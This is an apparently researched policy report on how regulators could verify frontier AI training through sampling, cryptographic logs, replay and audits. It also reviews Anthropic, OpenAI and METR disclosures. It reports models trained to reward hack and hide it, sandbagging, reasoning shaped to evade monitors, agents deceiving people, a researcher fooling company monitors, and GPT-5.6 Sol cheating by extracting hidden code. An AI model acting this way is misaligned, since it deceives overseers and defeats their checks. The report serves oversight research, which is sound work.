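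Penalties can't rise without limit. Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, notes that the EU's AI Act allows penalties of up to 7% of a company's global revenue. Even if a false statement brought the maximum penalty, a lie that gained the company 1% of revenue would be profitable on average unless the chance of exposure was above one in seven. Separating the penalty for a missing log from the penalty for a lie helps, since a missing log is much easier to detect. Regulators should also require specific claims. An investigator can disprove a claim that staff reviewed every reward signal before training, but would struggle to disprove a claim that the company takes safety seriously.

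### Letting developers choose their rules

Some proposals try to reduce how much developers must tell regulators. One is Fryer's, described earlier, which lets a developer either be transparent to an auditor and face lighter rules or keep its information secret and face strict liability.

Strict liability applies whether or not the developer was careless, so it works even when nobody can observe the developer's effort. In the earlier example, care costs the developer 10 and makes a flaw 40 percentage points less likely, which saves 80 in expected liability on a high-stakes run. Care would still be worthwhile if courts traced just over one in eight harms to their source. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability is weakest for the largest risks.

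On the transparency track, the developer's effort depends on whether the auditor examines evidence of care. If the auditor examines only how dangerous the model is, it may correctly identify a low-risk developer and then give it lighter rules that leave it little reason to stay careful. The choice of track can sort developers by what they know about their risks, but the auditor still has to monitor their effort.

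The sorting also fails if developers misjudge their own risks. Suppose a developer thinks a flaw would cause harm of 20 when it would really cause 200. It believes care would save only 8 in liability, so it doesn't spend the 10 that care costs. It may choose secrecy because it expects to pay little, or transparency because it expects the auditor to find nothing. An observer can therefore infer only the developer's beliefs from its choice, not the actual risk.

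### Testing before full approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) designs a policy for this kind of disagreement. In its model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm an AI system might do to others, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is. Liability for actual harm fails because optimists expect to pay too little. A tax set in advance could correct for each developer's optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimists because those who appeared more pessimistic would pay less.

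Their solution has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the system to a trial with a small number of users, then approves or withdraws it once the results are in. The regulator sets the size of the trial at

$$\mu_1 = \kappa \,\min\left\{\left(\alpha\,\Lambda\,\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\; 1\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the population and $\kappa$ is the number of users a trial needs to be certain of producing information. A trial with $\mu_1$ users produces information with probability $(\mu_1/\kappa)^\alpha$. $\Lambda$ compares the expected future benefit per person of that information with the expected net harm of adding one more user to the trial.

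As a hypothetical example, if $N$ is 1,000,000, $\kappa$ is 10,000, $\alpha$ is one half and $\Lambda$ is 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing information. A more optimistic developer who estimates $\Lambda$ at 0.02 would choose 10,000. The regulator needs only its own estimate to set the limit, and every developer in the model is optimistic enough to use the full allowance. The policy works even if the regulator doesn't commit to it in advance, because once the results are in, the regulator wants to approve beneficial systems and withdraw harmful ones anyway.

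The policy can still work when developers don't know their own risks, because a trial can reveal something neither side knew. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend liability instead when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. Frontier AI fits neither case neatly, because developers know far more about their training than regulators do, but nobody fully understands the risks.

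The model's main gap is that it leaves out hidden effort. In an earlier version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chooses how innovative its system will be, and testing followed by approval no longer guarantees the best outcome. Innovation isn't the same as care, but the result suggests that this policy may not control what a developer does before the trial.

A trial can still encourage care if carelessness makes the regulator more likely to withdraw the system. Suppose the trial finds half of all flaws, and care reduces the chance of withdrawal by 20 percentage points. Care is then worth its cost of 10 if the developer would lose more than 50 from withdrawal. If the trial finds only one flaw in 20, that loss would have to exceed 500. Small trials are likely to miss rare or slow-moving harms, so they give developers little incentive to prevent them. If a release can't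 be reversed, as when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the trial has to come before the release to be useful.

Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited trial. In their model, trial results are public, but a company that runs its own trial may be the only one to see the data. It could hide bad results just as it could hide a training log, unless the regulator had its own access to the data.

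## How can training records be made checkable?

A penalty for false statements deters a developer only if someone has a real chance of exposing the lie. Several methods raise that chance, from interviewing staff to using chips that sign a record of the software they run. The more demanding methods make it harder to deceive an auditor about which computations took place, but the simpler ones reveal more about how hard the developer looked for problems.

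### Interviews and documents

An auditor can start by reading the developer's documents and asking staff how they reached their decisions. This can establish who approved a release, which warnings they received and whether the company followed its own policy. It can also help the auditor judge how careful staff were, for example by revealing why someone stopped looking into a strange result, which a log of computations doesn't show.

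Interviews need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, whereas most of the other methods they study need years of research first. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less sure, because interviews fail if staff can lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 92% with 50 people and about 10% with two. Neither method finds a fault that nobody at the company has noticed.

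### Random samples

An auditor can find unnoticed faults by looking at the training material. In reinforcement learning, the auditor would pick episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. Redwood Research suggests this check for the kind of error that exposed the private reasoning of Anthropic's models to the reward function. That error affected about 8% of episodes in one case and less than 0.01% in another.

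If a share $p$ of episodes contains an error, and the reader recognises it every time, the chance of finding it in $n$ random samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of episodes with the error | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

For rare errors, the last column is roughly $3/p$. By the same rule, an auditor who finds no errors in 100 samples can be 95% confident only that errors affect no more than about 3% of episodes.

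Auditors can find errors with fewer samples by choosing where to look. The rarer error was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests focusing some checks on especially influential parts of the run. If an error affecting 0.01% of all episodes fell entirely within the last 1% of them, it would affect 1% of that group, and 299 samples from that group would be enough. Auditors can also automate some checks. A program can change only the reasoning text in an episode and test whether the score changes, which makes 30,000 checks practical.

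Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest the method takes little work and is ready to use.

Its main weakness is that readers have to know what they are looking for. Someone checking for exposed reasoning might have missed a reward for goblins. If readers overlook half the errors, they need about twice as many samples. The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from all the episodes and that nobody has altered them.

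### Tamper-evident logs

A *cryptographic commitment* stops a developer from secretly editing its files before an audit. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the auditor. Later the developer hands over the file, and the auditor computes the fingerprint again. If anyone has changed the file, the two fingerprints almost certainly won't match.

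Each entry in a log can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. Developers can also combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in the same way, until only one fingerprint remains. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, lets a developer show that one file belonged to the original set without revealing the other files.

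The techniques are well established and the fingerprints are small, but the files they are computed from, especially checkpoints, can be very large. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces storage by dividing training into blocks, saving the state only at the block boundaries, and recomputing the rest during an audit.

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true or complete when the developer made it. Even so, a developer that commits to its test plans and decision logs as it writes them cannot rewrite them after an incident without detection.

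### Re-running parts of the training

To check that a committed record is true, an auditor can repeat some of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying research results, gives a clear version of the procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the model's weights and the training algorithm's internal state at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
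2. At the end of each pass through the data, it hashes these files into a Merkle tree and publishes the final fingerprint.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. The random numbers do not exist until after the commitment, so the developer cannot know which segments to prepare.
4. The developer hands over the selected segments, and the auditor checks them against the published fingerprint.
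5. The auditor loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data and measures how far the result is from the recorded end weights.

The auditor has to allow for small differences, because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even when rerun on the same hardware.

The sampling formula applies here too. If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 59 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 1,000 segments or 100,000. Checking a longer run therefore repeats a smaller share of its computing. But if only one segment in 10,000 is false, re-running 59 has a 0.6% chance of catching one.

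*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes small alterations harder to hide. It records a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. Replay alone would catch a single false update 1% of the time and at least one of 300 false updates 95% of the time. The fingerprints add protection because an alteration must change many weights at once to avoid showing up in them. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system caught nearly all data tampering on a scale likely to matter. For the largest model, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

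This overhead is low enough for academic use, but frontier models are far larger. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check by re-running the training. One of the best defences against a fabricated record is to fix a random order for the training data in advance, but Baker and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the model generates its own data as it trains. The reward signals behind the goblins and the flattery were used in reinforcement learning, so this may be the stage regulators most need to check, even though re-running is least developed for it.

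A successful replay shows that the recorded steps lead to the recorded result, but it doesn't prove that the developer produced the model that way, since someone might construct a false record that passes. Researchers have proposed extra checks against this, but Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments. The auditor also needs a computing cluster that both sides trust with the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" for rival countries. This should be easier for a company and its own regulator.

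Replay also misses training that the developer never declared. In *compute accounting*, auditors compare the work a developer declares with the capacity of its chips. But a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task, so chip counts and hours give only a loose limit on how much training took place.

### Proofs about training data

Sometimes a regulator needs to know only whether a particular text was in the training data. For example, a model trained on the answers to a safety test will do misleadingly well on it. Liu and Sharma's records can show that a given text was or was not used in training, with the same overhead as the rest of their system. A search for exact text could still miss a reworded version of the test.

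In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to a dataset, its sources and the rules for what it may contain, then proves that every batch came from permitted data. This works for fine-tuning, where datasets are small compared with those for pretraining. The proof would show that a developer followed its data rules, but not that the rules covered the right dangers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

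A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor verify that a computation followed stated rules without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that ran it. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof exposes the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the auditor has to know which procedure the proof covers.

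Producing the proof takes far longer than the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of lightweight fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training on the same hardware would take more than 80 years. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

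Researchers have therefore turned to proving narrower claims. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how well the model did on it. Proving the main computations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof stops the developer from swapping in a better-behaved model for the test, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

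Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, prove that a score came from a declared reward model, a common type of grader. Each proof took between 50 and 206 seconds for reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, so auditors could spot-check scores but not verify every score in a large run. They do not claim to show that the reward model is well trained or aligned, and a careless developer could still prove that it used a bad grader as declared.

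Reliance on human judgement also limits what can be checked. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show that, under standard theoretical assumptions, no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that relies on outside answers, such as people's ratings. Such a method does exist if the source signs each answer. An auditor could then confirm who gave a rating, but not whether that person had thought about it.

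### Secure hardware

Some chips can run programs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. In *attestation*, the chip signs a measurement of the software loaded into this area, and an outsider can check the signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that also signs any code and data loaded later for training. An auditor with the full logs can then check them against what the chip received.

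This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and companies can already buy chips with the necessary features, but it is difficult to scale. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged the technology better suited to checks on a single chip than to full frontier training runs, because it did not yet protect work spread over several AI chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer system that also encrypts the links between chips. That removes one obstacle, but protecting a group of linked chips is still far from attesting a run on tens of thousands.

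Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever has physical control of the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cloud companies have to protect the hardware against physical attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that NVIDIA does not claim its system can withstand sophisticated tampering. If a developer owns its data centre, the company being audited also guards the hardware.

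A more modest use is to run the audit itself on secure chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025) does this for safety benchmarks, so outsiders can confirm the results without seeing the model. The approach verifies the test but not the training, and it still depends on the chip manufacturer.

### What was run and how hard anyone looked

The main limit of these methods as a remedy for moral hazard is that they can't reveal effort that leaves the training run unchanged. Suppose two developers train models with the same code and data, but only one investigates odd results, spending weeks on them without finding or changing anything. Both can produce a perfect proof that training went as declared, so under the informativeness principle the proof is no evidence of effort.

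A verified log of safety tests is somewhat better, because a developer has to run a test before it can prove that it did. But if the regulator requires only proof of some test, the developer can still comply by running a token one.

Checkable records can still help an auditor judge how much care a developer took. If the developer commits to its decision logs as it writes them, the auditor can see when staff first noticed a problem, how long they pursued it and who told them to stop.

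The sampling arithmetic also helps separate carelessness from bad luck. If an auditor finds an error in 8% of episodes, the developer would have had a 95% chance of finding it by reading just 36 episodes. Missing it suggests nobody looked, or nobody knew what to look for. Missing an error that takes 30,000 samples to find is much weaker evidence of carelessness. A regulator could therefore base its penalties partly on how easy an error would have been to find, as long as it judged this by what developers knew when they trained the model.

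### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What may still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, a few internal documents, company statements about training | Runs its own tests and interviews key staff over weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
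| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, records of compute and decisions | Repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff from several departments over months | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, internal messages about safety | Monitors the company for years and reviews major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
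| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, signed records from hardware, facilities at short notice | Uses several independent teams and tests the verification tools themselves | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

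When training effort is hidden, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably improves an audit the most. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements about training largely at face value, so the audit reveals little about effort beyond the company's own claims. An AAL-2 auditor can detect negligence, sloppy safety practices and selective reporting of favourable test results, mainly through the simple methods of sampling, interviewing and repeating tests. Much of the extra technology at higher levels protects against deliberate deception, although an AAL-3 auditor would also learn more about the company's care by watching it make decisions.

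Audits at every level depend on access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Giving outsiders secure access

Companies can reasonably worry that an auditor will leak their secrets or that someone will steal them from the auditor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The work drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

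The framework has three access levels (AL1 to AL3). At AL1, an evaluator can only send questions to the model and read its answers. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and more detailed documents, and AL3 gives full access to the weights, training data and development records. Brundage and colleagues' levels instead describe how far others can rely on the conclusions.

An *Access–Risk Matrix* rates how much each kind of access contributes to dangers such as theft, sabotage and accidental leaks. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Access to training data is high-risk in two respects, because it could help someone reproduce the model's capabilities and because sensitive data could leak by accident. An auditor who only checks training records doesn't need to change the model, so a developer can withhold the most dangerous kind of access.

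Hurel and colleagues match the risks with safeguards, including secure environments that files cannot leave, logs of what evaluators do, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure chips to protect both sides' information during an evaluation. So far, this has been done only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

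The RUSI ratings are indicative, and the framework covers independent evaluators but not government regulators. A regulator that held training logs would be at least as attractive to thieves, so similar safeguards would make sense for regulators too.

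## What have outsiders learned when developers shared training information?

Outsiders who received private information from a developer have several times reached conclusions about a model that they could not have supported with public material. They have learned less about how carefully developers train their models. The real cases also come from companies that chose to share, which may differ from those that did not. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what there is to find and decide who sees what.

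### Auditing games

In a *blind auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a hidden fault into a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. The auditors may get the model's weights and training data, or only *black-box access*, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to *reward hack*, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing what its developers wanted, and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

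The game shows that auditors can uncover a fault that a model has learned to hide, even without knowing what to look for. It does not show how much of their success came from training information, because teams also differ in skill and luck, and four teams are too few to separate these effects. If one of the four failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The game is also hard to repeat because, as *AuditBench* points out, it needs available human auditors, who cannot play again once they know the answer.

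*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game about *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people built the models and chose the tests, with the aim of defeating a blue team of the same size. The blue team did not know how the red team had trained any of the models. To win outright, it had to do three things:

- give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging;
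- give every innocent model no more than 50%;
- support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

*AuditBench* reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This matters for regulation because a model that sandbags on safety tests looks less dangerous than it is. An auditor at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels has little more than black-box access. But the two games used different models with different hidden faults, so comparing their results cannot quantify the benefit of better access.

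Both games also test only whether auditors can find a fault. An auditor who finds one still doesn't know whether the developer tried to prevent it. The best evidence so far about how careful developers are comes from mistakes they found in their own training and chose to report.

### Reasoning text that reached the graders

Developers and outside monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. This works less well if a grader reads the same text during training, because the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well without revealing its intentions. A developer that wants the text to stay informative has to withhold it from the graders.

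Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

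Outsiders could not have found this by testing the models. A model's reasoning text might contain nothing alarming because a grader penalised alarming text during training, or because the model had no alarming reasoning to begin with. To tell which, outsiders would need the records of what each grader received, and Anthropic holds those.

Even Anthropic does not know what effect the error had. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise on its own. The direct way to find out would be to repeat the training without the error, which only the developer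 can do.

The same document contains some evidence of care. Before training, Anthropic's staff checked the training tasks for exploitable flaws and for mismatches between what a task asked for and what it rewarded. They fixed many problems but know they missed others, and they have not measured how well the check works. They also tested a key part of the training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of them. When Mythos Preview had ten rounds to rewrite the detected examples and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

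So Anthropic put effort into checking its training, but it checked for tasks that rewarded the wrong behaviour. A task could pass these checks and still send the model's reasoning to the grader.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic, after the much smaller error in Opus 4.6. Graders had also read the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

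If a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable safeguard, as Redwood Research estimates, the effort required does not by itself explain why Anthropic omitted it. Moral hazard could explain it, since a company that bears little of the possible harm may skip even an easy check. Redwood's explanation is more charitable. It says Anthropic's argument that its models were safe did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability was not a top priority, and it thinks the company takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more. A regulator that knew only the 8% figure could not tell which explanation was right without also knowing what Anthropic's staff were checking instead.

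The error may not be the main source of pressure on the reasoning text. Anthropic also disclosed that it trains new models early on with transcripts from older models. Those models learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A fine for each exposed episode would not affect this inherited pressure.

Redwood Research also unintentionally tested how well outside specialists can judge a developer's care. In the article that criticised Anthropic, it applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. It believed this because OpenAI's models openly described their intention to misbehave, and because it had heard of staff working hard on the problem. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood had relied on the models' behaviour and the company's reputation, neither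 of which revealed the error.

### How far to trust OpenAI's account

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its disclosure. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that some of OpenAI's graders, which were language models, had received the reasoning text of the models they scored. OpenAI found the problem when it ran a new automatic detection system over past training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes, so about 200 random samples would probably have revealed the problem.

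OpenAI concluded that monitors could still rely on the reasoning text. It had three main pieces of evidence:

- **The graders' scores.** Letting a grader read the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores it gave.
- **A monitorability score.** OpenAI has a measure of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and it stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
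- **Deliberate exposure.** In several experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning text on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

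The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to pick up. Suppose a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down in those and no others. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. Only 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million, would have carried this pressure. (The review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.)

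Whether so little pressure could matter depends on how much training there was. The review uses a rough rule. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the reasoning text's effect on the reward, as a fraction of the total standard deviation of the reward. Training on $N$ episodes then changes the reasoning about as much as training on

$$N_{\text{eff}} = rN$$

episodes in which the reward depends on nothing else. OpenAI's evidence puts a ceiling on $r$, but an outsider cannot turn that into a ceiling on the damage without knowing $N$. OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research calls this the most important fact missing from the disclosure.

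The reviewer filled the gap with a guess. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison could have missed an effect on 1% of scores. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), the affected amount could be as high as

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

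Redwood Research thinks this is plausibly more training than was used in almost all the published research on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning uninformative.

OpenAI's experiments with deliberate exposure partly answer this objection. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But he noted that rare admissions of bad goals might respond at a different speed, and he put the chance that the error had suppressed them at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, he expected a model's reasoning to show when it was trying to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

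How convincing the whole account is depends on how a reader treats what OpenAI left out. Redwood Research distinguishes three standards:

| Standard | How the reader treats missing information | Verdict on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the best | It probably supports the company's conclusion | Very reasonable |
| Ignore undefended evidence | Only evidence that the company has shared counts | Somewhat weaker |
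| Assume the worst | The company may have picked what to report | Not at all convincing |

The reviewer mainly used the middle standard. The unraveling argument depends on outsiders assuming the worst when a developer stays silent, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide the scale of its training, so its silence is hard to interpret. A regulator that received the figure in confidence could estimate the possible damage much more accurately.

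The exchange also improved the disclosure. The reviewer struggled to evaluate the draft's central claims when he first read it, and OpenAI then added answers to all of his most important questions. On one point, staff told him they thought his scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons, an assurance that helps only readers who trust OpenAI.

### METR's access since 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has had more varied access to developers' private information than Redwood had in these reviews. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

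When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an *assurance checklist*, a set of questions about assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For example, METR had used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That judgement is only as reliable as the reasoning text, and an outside evaluator has to ask the developer whether training has distorted it.

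The public cannot assess the answers in detail because METR redacted the checklist's specific language and further details. Lucas Sato of METR said it also redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The answers are also statements rather than records, though they still have some value because a company caught lying would damage a relationship it may want to keep.

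METR went further that autumn, when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal team, sample data from its tests and interviews with key employees. METR then asked about matters such as the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

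METR agreed that the risk was very low. For Opus 4.1, its agreement rested on information that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR judged the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe the most important ones in general terms. Anthropic also changed its argument in response to the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

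METR asked, among other things, how much training pressure might have made the chain of thought harder to monitor. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the confusion over Opus 4's exposed reasoning. In most of the economic models of disclosure, the developer's knowledge is either given or comes from tests it pays for, but here an outsider's question seems to have helped a developer understand its own training better.

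The review did not stop similar errors. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a few months later, had both of the later technical faults. Some of its training may have taken place before the review, so this is only weak evidence that outside questions don't make developers more careful. But it shows that a developer can answer a question about one model and still make the same kind of mistake with the next.

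Developers that cooperate with outside reviewers can still receive unfavourable reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic did not end the arrangement, and METR published two more reviews of its risk reports that autumn.

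### Four companies at once

The widest access came in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared private information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast it was progressing.

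METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows which conclusions depended on private information. The companies reported incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions or deceived people, which helped METR judge what agents might attempt. Facts about the models' architecture mattered even more, because they let METR state that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of seeing a complicated plan. METR also tested models without written reasoning, but those tests could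 show only that a model failed the tasks it was given, whereas the architecture sets a general limit.

According to METR, this breadth and depth of access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The private information therefore allowed METR to be more definite, but it did not reverse a public conclusion.

METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true even if a company's graders were accidentally shown the reasoning, as happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI. To rule out such accidents, a regulator would have to ask what the graders had received and check the answer against a sample of the records.

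METR learned things through direct access that a questionnaire would not have revealed. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a real AI would have been less successful. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during another three-week exercise. These exercises tested how companies monitor finished models, not how they train them, but the same approach could work for training.

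The terms of the pilot gave METR more independence than before. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they kept other protections, which METR describes openly:

- A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
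- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. It also says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The lack of comparisons would be a serious gap for a regulator that has a limited budget and must decide which developer to audit first.

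### When an evaluator's own test fails

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows private information filling a hole in an outsider's evidence. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one case, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

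| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

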